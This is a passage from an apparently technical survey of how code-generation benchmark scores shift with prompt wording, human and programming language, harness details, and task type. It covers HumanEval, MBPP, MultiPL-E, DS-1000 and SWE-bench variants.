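The paper summarizes these losses as 20–40%, which understates its results. Across its seven models, contradictory descriptions lowered HumanEval scores by an average of 61 percentage points. But no program can fully satisfy a contradictory description, and a program that follows the added requirement will fail the original tests. The very low scores in the last column are therefore mostly due to the mismatch between the description and the tests.

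The incomplete and ambiguous versions are better evidence. At least 98% of GPT-4's HumanEval programs ran without an error for these descriptions, as for the originals. The failures among them were wrong answers, so the harness had evidently found runnable code. Larbi and colleagues counted 3,114 errors that stopped programs from the largest models, and 2,573 were type errors. Python reports a type error when, for example, a test calls a function with the wrong number of arguments. Many of these programs may have defined functions with the wrong arguments, since an MBPP description without its tests doesn't specify them.

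*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller changes. GPT-5-mini removed a single requirement from a description, replaced precise words with vaguer ones, or added typing mistakes and broken formatting. The researchers then tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems. Removing a requirement lowered scores by up to 15.3%. Vaguer words had a moderate effect that varied between benchmarks, while typing mistakes and broken formatting had almost no effect.

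LiveCodeBench scores fell least. Its problem statements include numerical limits, input formats and examples, so one part can often make up for a gap in another. The same thing can happen in HumanEval. One problem is to write a function that inserts a number between every two neighbors in a list. The damaged version leaves out where the number goes but keeps an example in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so a model that uses the example can still solve the problem.

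The figures for vaguer wording may be too high. Some of these rewrites also changed the function's name, for example from `intersperse` to `place_between`, while the tests stayed the same. Unless the harness calls the function by its new name, a correct program will fail.

### The same information in different words

Changing the style of a prompt without changing its meaning is difficult. The best-known attempt is *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a test suite from Amazon that applies more than 30 kinds of small edit to HumanEval and MBPP prompts. Some edits swap letters in the docstring, replace words with synonyms, or translate a sentence into German and back. Others change the format of function names, for example from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`. To test edits to code, *ReCode* adds the first half of the reference solution to the prompt, then renames variables, turns `for`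 loops into `while` loops, or moves line breaks.

They made five random versions of a prompt for each kind of edit and had the model write one program for each. A problem counted as solved only if every program passed. These are the results for CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model they tested:

| What changed | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, all versions | MBPP, original | MBPP, all versions |
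|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Code syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Code formatting | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

The original scores are higher in the last two rows because the prompt already contained half a solution.

These are worst-case figures, so they look larger than the average effect would. There are ten kinds of docstring edit, and a model had to solve a problem under up to 50 prompts to get credit for it. If a model had a 95% chance of success on each of 50 prompts, independently, it would pass all of them only about 8% of the time. Wang and colleagues also measured changes in both directions. On HumanEval, docstring edits changed the outcome for 35.4% of the problems (58 problems) in at least one version. Judging by the scores, the model had originally solved about half of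 these, and had failed the other half but then solved them with an edited prompt. The edits made individual results unstable, but they may have changed the average score much less than the table suggests.

The edits didn't always preserve the meaning. Five people compared a sample of original and edited prompts, and a majority judged the meaning to be exactly the same in 90% of cases. In one example, a synonym tool changed "string" to "chain" and replaced "are" with "equal" in "words which are at least 4 characters long". If a model fails on this prompt, the cause could be the lost information as well as the unfamiliar wording.

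Formatting had a small effect on GPT-4o, a newer model. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) put the HumanEval prompts into three standard text formats (JSON, Markdown and YAML) without changing the wording. In a fourth version, a model from Mistral rewrote the docstrings. GPT-4o answered every prompt, including the originals, ten times, producing 8,200 programs in total. Consistent formatting raised the solve rate slightly, but the rewritten docstrings lowered it significantly. Having an AI model tidy a benchmark's wording may therefore make the problems harder, perhaps because small details get lost.

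Rewording can also help. In *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2024) had a model pick out and explain the important terms in a problem, then added the explanations to the prompt. In one HumanEval problem, models tended to read "even digits" as "even numbers", although only single digits count. The method raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score from 85.4% to 93.3% on HumanEval, but only from 89.4% to 90.2% on MBPP, where the descriptions are simpler. On HumanEval+, which has more tests, the gain was 3.1 points instead of 7.9, so some of the additional programs that passed HumanEval were probably still wrong. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve on HumanEval. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, a common way to improve answers, lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 72.6% to 58.5%.

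*From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026) searched for general rewriting rules that make problems easier for a model without adding facts, such as writing "n is at least 1 and at most 100000" instead of using mathematical symbols. The search ignored failures from timeouts and missing imports, since these don't come from misreading the problem. On new problems, the rules fixed up to 21.6% of the failures on LiveCodeBench and 13.8% on APPS. These figures only cover problems the model had failed at first, so they don't show how many it had solved but would fail after rewriting. Some of the failures might also have passed on a second try with the original text.

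### Gaps, memorized answers and system prompts

DS-1000 has two official layouts. In the Insertion layout, the model fills a gap and can see the code on both sides of it. The Completion layout moves the information after the gap to before it, because some models can only continue a text from left to right. Lai and colleagues found that Codex-002 solved 43.3% of the problems with Insertion and 39.2% with Completion. Excluding the 155 Matplotlib problems, which have only one layout, the gain from Insertion was nearly five points. The gain was largest for TensorFlow, where the score rose from 39.3% to 53.4%. InCoder-6B, a much weaker model, gained only 0.1 points overall.

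Both layouts are meant to contain the same information, so the difference in scores probably comes from how well a model uses that information. This difference also makes published scores harder to compare. *StarCoder* (2023), a report on an open code model, gives Completion scores for every model but Insertion scores only for the StarCoder models and InCoder-6B, which could fill gaps. A table that used each model's better score would favor those models.

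A lower score after rewording may also mean that the original wording had prompted a memorized answer. Lai and colleagues tested this with 20 problems from numpy-100, a set of exercises whose solutions appear thousands of times on GitHub. Codex-002 solved 72.5% of the original problems. When the researchers reworded them or changed the surrounding code, it solved 50.8%. When they changed the task without making it harder, for instance by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum, it solved 23.6%. In 36% of these cases, it gave the answer to the original problem.

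The effect was smaller on DS-1000 itself, whose problems are less widely copied. Codex-002 scored 49.8% on reworded problems, compared with 53.2% on their originals. It scored 38.2% on problems with a changed task, compared with 47.2% on their originals, and 21.0% on problems the researchers deliberately made harder, compared with 46.8% on the originals. Larbi and colleagues acknowledge that memorization could also explain part of the drop in their study, since changing a familiar description removes the advantage of having seen it.

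Many harnesses also use a system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the problem. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, compared five system prompts in Java and Python. The first only tells the model to act as a skilled code generator. Each of the others adds one more rule: follow the function header exactly, handle invalid input, think step by step in private, and cover enough edge cases to pass all possible tests. They tested the prompts on models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and on GPT-OSS-20B, with and without solved examples and with different sampling settings, for 360 combinations.

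More detailed instructions didn't steadily improve scores. The same system prompt could help in one combination and hurt in another, and Java scores varied much more than Python scores. Including solved examples sometimes lowered the larger Qwen models' scores. An instruction to handle invalid input could plausibly lower scores if it leads a program to raise an error where the tests expect an ordinary value. But each system prompt includes all the rules of the one before it, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a rule to the earlier ones, not the effect of that rule alone.

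### When the harness can't find the code

Joining the prompt and the output works only if the model continues the prompt directly. Chat models usually write an explanation and put the code between lines of three backticks, known as Markdown fences. If a harness runs the whole reply as Python, the explanation or the fence causes a syntax error, and the harness marks a correct program as wrong. A harness that extracts only the first fenced block can also fail if the model puts a helper function or an example in a separate block.

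Missing imports are another common cause. HumanEval's first prompt imports `List` and uses it in the function header. A chat model may return the function without the import line. If the harness adds the reply to the original prompt, the program still works, but if it runs the reply alone, Python can stop at the unknown name before any test begins. Zhuo and colleagues found that chat models often left out import lines given in BigCodeBench's Complete prompts. Their main score, which they call calibrated, restores the missing lines before running the tests. The GPT-4o results above are calibrated scores.

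Stop sequences, the strings at which a harness cuts off the output, can also remove correct code. HumanEval's original rule stops the output where a second function begins, which cuts off a helper function that a model has placed below the main one. DS-1000 uses different stop sequences, including a comment that marks the end of the solution. Lai and colleagues also noticed that smaller models often wrote extra comments instead of code, which a better harness can't fix because the reply contains no solution.

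Length limits have a similar effect. Larbi and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, or word pieces, per answer. That is enough for most HumanEval functions, but a model that explains its approach at length before writing code could reach the limit before finishing the code.

Error types help separate these problems from misunderstandings. If a new prompt format causes many more syntax errors and unknown names, the harness is the first thing to check. If the programs run but give wrong answers, as GPT-4's did on incomplete HumanEval descriptions, the model more likely misread the problem or lacked information it needed.

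### Are newer models less sensitive?

Typing mistakes and unusual formatting seem to affect newer models less. In ReCode in 2022, formatting changes made CodeGen fail many problems it had otherwise solved, whereas Akli et al. and Thureck et al. found little effect on newer models in 2026. The comparison is rough because ReCode reports worst cases and the later studies report averages.

Models show less sign of improvement when a problem is missing information. None of the ten models Akli and colleagues tested was robust to the removal of a requirement, and the type of flaw and the benchmark mattered more than the model's capability. A better model can make better guesses, but it has no way to determine which of several reasonable readings the tests require.

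Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, studied how models make that guess. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 by drawing programs for the same problem and checking whether they all gave the same outputs on the test inputs. To decide how many programs to draw, they used the formula

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

If k programs in a row behave identically, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the chance of the next one behaving differently is at most ε. For example, after 59 programs that behave identically, we can be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5%.

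One MBPP problem asks for the maximum value in a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number of either kind, but the tests require the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable. When all the programs use the same wrong reading, sampling more of them doesn't help, so pass@100 is no higher than pass@1.

Even with the original descriptions, models consistently wrote programs with the same wrong behavior for over 3% of HumanEval problems, about 11% of MBPP problems and 32% of LiveCodeBench problems. With deliberately vague descriptions, the MBPP figure rose above 50%. The LiveCodeBench figure may include difficult problems that a model consistently gets wrong for reasons other than an unclear description, because the method only checks that the programs agree with each other and fail. The MBPP comparison is more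 convincing because only the descriptions change, not the tasks.

The newest models in these studies, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so the results don't show how sensitive the strongest models of late 2026 are to wording and layout.

### Should benchmark prompts be vague?

Real users often write vague requests, so a benchmark with carefully worded prompts may overestimate how well a model works in practice. Larbi and colleagues argue this about HumanEval and MBPP, whose descriptions they consider too clean to represent ordinary requirements. DS-1000's conversational prompts are closer to what people write.

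A test suite usually accepts only one reading of the task description. If the description allows several, a model can do exactly what the prompt asks and still fail, so its score depends partly on whether it guesses the intended one. Repository benchmarks have the same problem when their tests require details missing from the task description.

Most benchmarks give the model a single prompt and no chance to ask what the request means, as a human programmer could. Austin and colleagues had people give their model short hints that corrected its code or clarified the task. The solve rate rose from 30% without help to 65% after four turns of conversation.

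In that experiment, people noticed what was wrong, but models are not very good at noticing it themselves. Larbi and colleagues asked seven models to tell clear descriptions from flawed ones, and the best result on HumanEval was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Another approach is to have the model generate several programs and ask the user a question if the programs behave differently. Richter and Papadakis point out that this fails when every program makes the same wrong assumption, because the model then appears certain and the user gets no warning.

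## What happens when the description or the solution is in another language?

A benchmark problem has a description in a human language, such as English or Hindi, and a solution in a programming language, such as Python or Rust. Either language can change without the other. MBXP, MultiPL-E and HumanEval-X all keep their descriptions in English, so a high score on one of them doesn't show how well a model handles a request in Spanish.

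### Descriptions in other human languages

*Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) introduced ODEX, a set of 945 Python problems with descriptions in English, Spanish, Japanese or Russian. Each language has its own problems, so a low score in Russian could simply mean that the Russian problems are harder. ODEX works better for comparing two models within one language. For example, *StarCoder* reports that StarCoderBase did better than StarCoder on the English problems but slightly worse on the others.

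*HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) presents the same problems in 23 natural languages. GPT-4 translated each HumanEval description and then translated the result back into English. The researchers compared this English text with the original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. If the score was below 0.95, GPT-4 translated the description again, up to three times, and the researchers dropped problems that still scored too low. They also checked a random sample by hand. Eighty problems remained, each available in 12 programming languages.

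The differences between human languages were small. On Python, GPT-4 averaged 78.5% in the six languages with the most online text (English among them), 78.8% in the next eight, and 77.6% in the other nine. It scored 71.3% in Greek and 81.3% in Vietnamese, a difference of eight problems. The paper says that models did consistently worse in the third group, but CodeGen2-16B scored slightly higher there than in the second. The true effect of language may be larger, since the filter probably removed the problems that were hardest to translate, and GPT-4 may have learned HumanEval well enough to restore the original English from a poor translation.

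In *mHumanEval*, Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri (2024) covered all 164 HumanEval problems in 204 languages. They produced up to 13 machine translations of each description and kept the one with the best automatic quality scores. One of their two quality measures doesn't support 104 of the languages, so they judged those translations by back-translation alone. Native speakers with a computing background also translated the problems into 15 languages, and their translations scored nearly the same as the machine ones. However, only two of those 15 are among the 136 languages with the least online text, so the translations are least certain for the languages in which models do worst.

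GPT-4o scored above 85% in the 25 languages with the most online text and averaged 73.8% across all 204. GPT-3.5 averaged 36.0%. WizardCoder did very well in English but averaged 9.8%; its training data contained little text in other languages. Some failures had little to do with understanding the problem. When asked in Nyanja, a language of southern Africa, for a program that detects leap years, GPT-3.5 replaced Python's `print` with the Nyanja word `sindikiza`, so the program couldn't run.

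Newer models still show differences, though English isn't always best. Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, gave models the same problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Where a benchmark had no official version in a language, they used machine translation, and native speakers corrected the result. They ran each test five times and took the median:

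| Problems | Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4% | 56.9% | 55.6% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 58.3% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| AtCoder, hardest level | o3-mini | 50.3% | 63.5% | 52.4% |
| AtCoder, second-easiest level | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 76.2% | 49.7% | 69.3% |

AtCoder is a Japanese contest site that publishes its problems in Japanese and English. Models usually did best in a language that the benchmark officially supports. Tokumasu and colleagues argue that new translations avoid contamination, because they can't have been in the training data. But this also makes the comparison less fair. A model may have seen the official version, so a lower score on the translation could come from unfamiliarity with the text as well as from the language. In their results, GPT-4o scored 28.8% on BigCodeBench in English and 57.3% in Japanese,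 which looks wrong because the other models did better in English.

Other benchmarks don't start from English problems. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of ten languages wrote 300 tasks about matters such as text encoding and local conventions. The best of six models passed 63.1% of them. The tasks have no direct English equivalent, so this score can't be used to measure how much worse a model does outside English.

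### How MultiPL-E translates a problem

Cassano and colleagues' MultiPL-E translates problems into other programming languages. The model writes the solution, so MultiPL-E only has to translate the function header, the description and the tests. This keeps the translation manageable even though programming languages differ in what they can express. MultiPL-E uses 18 small compilers, one per language, of about 200 lines each.

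HumanEval's problem 136 asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` in place of either if there isn't one. These are its header and one of its tests in Python, followed by the Rust version that MultiPL-E's rules give:

```python
def largest_smallest_integers(lst):

assert largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
```

```rust
fn largest_smallest_integers(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>) {

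assert_eq!(largest_smallest_integers(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
```

The compiler starts with the types, which Rust requires but the Python header lacks. Most HumanEval problems do include types, and Cassano and colleagues added them to the few that don't. For MBPP, the compiler infers them from the values in the tests. A Python list of integers becomes `Vec<isize>`, and a number that may be missing becomes `Option<isize>`.

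Next, the compiler converts the values, working inwards through any nested lists. In Rust, the list literal gains `vec!`, and 1 becomes `Some(1)` because a plain number and an optional number are different types. The compiler then chooses an equality check. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, but in JavaScript `[1, 2] === [1, 2]` is false because the two arrays are separate objects, so the JavaScript tests use a library function that compares the contents.

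Finally, the compiler turns the description into a comment and replaces Python terms with the target language's. In Perl, which traditionally has no separate true and false values, "dictionary" becomes "hash" and "return True" becomes "return 1". Examples keep Python's `>>>` marker, but the compiler translates their values as it does those in the tests.

### When translation changes the task

Problem 136 is arguably easier in Rust than in Python. The Rust header shows that either number may be missing, but the Python header doesn't. Rust's usual way of finding a maximum returns `None` for an empty sequence, as the problem requires. Codex's Python solution, which Cassano and colleagues printed, called `max` on `None` and crashed on two of the three tests shown.

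Java has no built-in tuples, so its translation of the same problem uses an outside library called javatuples, which the model has to use correctly. Bash is harder still, because its functions have no named parameters and the translation passes lists as text separated by spaces, which the program has to split before it can start on the problem.

Some problems can't be tested in certain languages. MultiPL-E omits five in languages such as Rust, including one that asks for the integers in a list that may contain any kind of value. Cassano and colleagues also dropped three problems whose prompts contain helper functions, leaving at most 161 in any language.

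Small choices in the translation also affect scores. MultiPL-E's Perl prompts include a line that names the function's arguments, and removing it lowered Codex's score by 8 points. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments raised its score by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP.

### How MBXP and HumanEval-X differ

The converter that Athiwaratkun and colleagues built for MBXP and Multilingual HumanEval also infers types from the tests. If an argument is a whole number in one test and a decimal in another, it chooses a type that covers both. According to Cassano and colleagues, the converter uses very general types such as Java's `Object` more often than MultiPL-E does, which makes the code less typical of the language. They also object that MBXP's prompts include the tests used for scoring.

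The example in the MBXP paper shows how a translated test can go wrong. The Java test stores the function's result as an `int` and then calls `equals` on it, which Java doesn't allow. No solution could pass the test as printed, so the version in the benchmark is presumably different.

HumanEval-X avoids some of these risks because people translated its problems, and it has a correct solution for every problem in each of its languages. A model wrote MBXP's solutions, and *CatCode* (2024) used HumanEval-X for some of its experiments because MBXP doesn't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

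### Solve rates by programming language

In 2022, Cassano and colleagues found that a later version of Codex solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python and about 48% in JavaScript. Its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript also did not differ significantly from its Python score. On MBPP, it did significantly better in Python than in any other language.

The gap between two programming languages can also depend on the number of samples. On HumanEval-X, *CodeGeeX* (2023) reports that CodeGen-Multi-16B had a pass@1 of 19.2% in Python and 15.0% in Java. At pass@100, the model scored higher in Java (60.6%) than in Python (55.2%).

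Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, made a cleaner comparison with contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Every program reads text and prints text, so the same tests work in all 12 languages. They converted LeetCode's problems, which originally ask for a function, to this format. These are the pass@1 scores of five of their 24 models, in percent, on problems from February to May 2025:

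| Model | Python | C++ | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 58.9 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
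| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 6.3 | 28.8 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 |

Averaged over all models, scores were better in Python, but the top three models did slightly better in C++, so the paper is wrong to conclude that Python is consistently ahead. The largest drops were in models such as OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which had no specific training in multiple programming languages.

Raihan and colleagues also give average scores in five programming languages, but these figures are hard to trust. For all six models, the Java and C++ scores are about 9 points below the Python score, and the JavaScript and Ruby scores are either zero or about 26 points below the Python score. Models as different as GPT-4o and Aya would be unlikely to show such similar gaps if each score came from a separate test.

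### Explanations for the gaps

The most common explanation is the amount of training data. Codex generally did better in widely used languages, but Lua was its ninth-best language on HumanEval despite accounting for only 0.2% of GitHub activity.

Counting files in a language may underestimate how much of it a model was trained on. Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained separate models on Python, Java and JavaScript. The Python model did well in Java, while the Java model solved almost nothing in Python. They suggest this is because Python files often contain pieces of other languages, such as a string that holds a web page's JavaScript, while Java files rarely contain Python.

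Static typing, where a compiler checks types before the program runs, seems to matter less. C++ and Java are both statically typed, and their average scores in Multi-LCB were the closest to Python's. Cassano and colleagues found no overall effect of typing on Codex's performance. They also ran its TypeScript programs without the type check, and the solve rate barely changed, so the programs the check rejected were mostly wrong anyway. But replacing the precise types in the TypeScript prompts with `any` lowered the score by 2.5 points.

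Compile errors are a bigger problem in languages that barely appear in a model's training data. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that they were a major cause of failure in these languages, and that adding a few solved examples to the prompt reduced them. In Racket, Codex often generated Markdown text instead of a program, perhaps because Racket files begin with `#lang racket`, which looks like a Markdown heading.

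The test harness can also create a gap between languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types added. The low JavaScript score seems more likely to come from problems reading the input or formatting the output than from an inability to write JavaScript. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that their strict format can cause such failures. They also allowed every program six seconds per test. C++ usually runs much faster than Python, so the same slow algorithm could pass in C++ and time out in Python.

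### Does a translated benchmark measure the same skill?

A model's Python score is not always a good guide to its score in other languages. GPT-OSS-120B's scores in eight other languages were within about one point of its Python score. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.1% in Rust and OpenReasoning-Nemotron scored 2.8%, though they were only two points apart in Python. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was ahead of GPT-OSS-120B in Python but 23 points behind it in Rust.

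A model's solve rate in another language depends at least on how well it can work out a method and how well it can express that method in the language. Athiwaratkun and colleagues partly separated these abilities by putting a Python solution in the prompt and asking for the same function in Java. Their Java model's score rose from 20% to 36%, even though it had little ability in Python. Many of its earlier failures must therefore have come from not finding a method.

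This result also weakens an argument about contamination. Cassano and colleagues reasoned that Codex could not have gained much from memorizing HumanEval's Python solutions, because it did equally well on new translations. But a model that has memorized a Python solution might be able to translate it, so memorization could raise its scores in every language.

Translated problems are also still exercises written for Python, while programmers mostly use Bash and Rust for other kinds of tasks. For *McEval* (2024), developers instead wrote about 50 new problems for each of 40 languages. These can suit each language better, but a difference in score between two languages may then come from the problems rather than from the model's ability in each language.

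### Languages in repository tasks

Benchmarks that ask models to repair real software have the same difficulty, because each language comes with its own projects. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python, and several newer benchmarks cover other languages. They disagree about which languages are hard:

| Benchmark | Highest solve rate | Lowest solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| *APEX-SWE* (2026), average over models | Python, 27.3% | Java, 10.0% |
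| *SWE-Nexus* (2026), average over models and harnesses | Java, 37.1% | JavaScript, 12.7% |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), GPT 5.5 | Rust, 93.0% | Go, 61.9% |

In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), most models did relatively well in Go and Python, while their scores in JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost zero to over 30%. Scores differed at least as much between repositories. In some repositories every model scored below 10%, while in others certain models exceeded 50%.

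The choice of projects probably explains much of the disagreement. All the Java tasks in *APEX-SWE* use one publishing platform, whose style of programming the models found difficult. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, 397 of the 428 Go tasks come from GitHub's command-line tool. The benchmark's reference solutions also vary in size, averaging 331 lines across 12 files for the 174 tasks from the TypeScript library Material UI, but 35 lines in two files for the 42 tasks from the Java library jackson-databind. Models solved far fewer tasks when the fix involved more than one file, so a low TypeScript score may mostly reflect the size of the fixes.

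These results also don't fit the claim in the survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) that models' abilities fall steeply in C++, Rust and Lua. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, seven of the 11 models scored highest in Rust. The benchmark's percentages imply only 42 to 50 tasks per language, so one task is worth about two points, but GPT 5.5 scored 15 points higher in Rust than in Python, which is hard to reconcile with a steep fall.

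Models from late 2026 also do well in less common programming languages. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) has 202 tasks from 129 repositories in 13 such languages. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% of them at pass@1, and GPT 6.1 Sol solved about 78%. *Longtail-SWE* has no matching set of Python tasks, so it's unclear how much better these models would have done in Python. Which model does best can still depend on the language. *SWE-Nexus* tested models in the same harness, Claude Code, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks in Go, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, while GPT-5.5 solved the most in Java and Kotlin.

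## What changes when the tasks are contests, data science or real repositories instead of exercises?

An exercise from HumanEval or MBPP needs only a few lines of code that follow a short description. Contest problems also require an efficient algorithm, data-science problems require knowledge of particular libraries, and repository tasks require finding and editing the right lines in a large project. Models usually score lower on these tasks, but scores can also change because the tasks tend to be longer and because, in repository tasks, the harness supplies the model's tools and limits its time.

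### What each kind of task requires

Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues calculated in *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) that HumanEval's reference solutions average 54 tokens and the longest has 240. They also graded benchmarks by how much outside code a solution needs. At the lowest level, a solution needs only the language's built-in features. At the middle levels it imports a library, and at the highest it uses code from other files in the same project. None of the benchmarks they graded required more than libraries, so a model could do well on all of them without reading an existing project.

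In a contest, a correct method can still fail for being too slow. In "Backspace", the CodeContests problem described earlier, a program could try every way of replacing letters with backspaces. But each extra letter doubles the work, and a 30-letter string has over a billion possibilities. Comparing the two strings from the end takes a single pass. When Chen and colleagues also accepted as correct the programs that failed only by running out of time, Codex's score with 1,000 samples rose by less than 3 points on introductory APPS problems but more than doubled on interview problems, from 3.7% to 7.9%.

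DS-1000's solutions are shorter on average than HumanEval's, but writing them requires knowing which library function to use and what it returns. A programmer who has never used Pandas could understand a problem and still not be able to write the one line it needs.

In a repository task, most of the code already exists. The model has to find the part that causes the problem and change it without breaking the rest.

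### How SWE-bench builds a task

SWE-bench, the best-known repository benchmark, takes its tasks from GitHub, where users report bugs or request features in "issues" and programmers propose changes in "pull requests". To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed test files.

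Next, they ran the tests. They added the pull request's new tests to the old code and recorded the results, then added the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. A task needed at least one test that failed the first time and passed the second. They also dropped tasks with installation or runtime errors, which left 2,294. Each has five parts:

| Part | Content | Does the model see it? |
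|---|---|---|
| Issue text | The bug report or request, 195 words on average | Yes |
| Repository state | The code before the fix, on average 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, not counting tests | Yes, or a selection |
| Reference solution | The original human fix, on average 32.8 lines in 1.7 files | No |
| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, 9.1 on average | No |
| Regression tests | Tests that pass both before and after the fix, with a median of 51 | No |

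The model submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The harness applies it and runs the fail-to-pass tests, which check the requested change, and the regression tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests per task is misleading, because about 60% of tasks have only one and one task has 1,633.

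One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue reports that Sphinx formats a section called "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a certain setting is on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for such tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off, so the patch failed and the model scored zero on the task, even though its edit was partly correct.

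The first models tested on SWE-bench couldn't search the repository. The harness chose files by matching keywords in the issue and put them in the prompt, and the model had to write a patch in a single reply. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks this way. In almost half of the tasks, the keyword search, with a limit of 27,000 tokens, found none of the files that needed editing. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 4.8%, so finding the files was only part of the difficulty. Claude 2 also had trouble with the patch format, and only 43% of its patches in the keyword-search runs were well-formed enough to apply to the code.

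### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Some SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or unsuitable tests. For SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tasks have the same format as those in SWE-bench.

Most of the 500 are small repairs. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, compared the reviewers' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need with the size of the reference solutions:

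| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The estimates of how long the tasks take may be too low. In a small trial that Brand and Denain cite, engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks from the shortest category, though the engineers may not have known the code well. The tasks also come from a narrow range of projects, with nearly half from the web framework Django.

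SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, leaves out small edits. Its reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 from 11 repositories are public, and most published scores use these. Another 858 are kept private to check later whether models have become too specialized in the public ones, and the remaining 276 come from startups' private code.

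A Pro task gives the model more information than a Verified task. Besides a rewritten issue, it includes a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. One task is to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, a catalog run by the Internet Archive. The requirements name a new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and state that the program must log a warning and skip the result if a search returns more than one book.

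These additions have a large effect. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full description and 8.4% with the rewritten issue alone. The paper attributes the drop to tests rejecting correct patches because they check for details that the issue doesn't mention. But the requirements also specify what to build, so some of the rejected patches were probably wrong.

OpenAI has since found serious flaws in many tasks from both benchmarks. It stopped reporting Verified scores and, according to The Decoder, also withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

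### Following one model across scenarios

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested the same 12-billion-parameter Codex model on HumanEval and on all three levels of APPS:

| Problems | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| APPS, introductory | 4.1% | 20.2% |
| APPS, interview | 0.14% | 2.0% |
| APPS, competition | 0.02% | 1.1% |

Codex's pass@1 on the introductory APPS problems was a seventh of its HumanEval score, although some of these problems are as simple as counting vowels. The full-program format of most APPS problems, which differed from Codex's main training data, is a more likely explanation at this level than harder algorithms. APPS also has more tests per problem, and Chen and colleagues noted that a lower temperature would have raised the APPS pass@1 scores.

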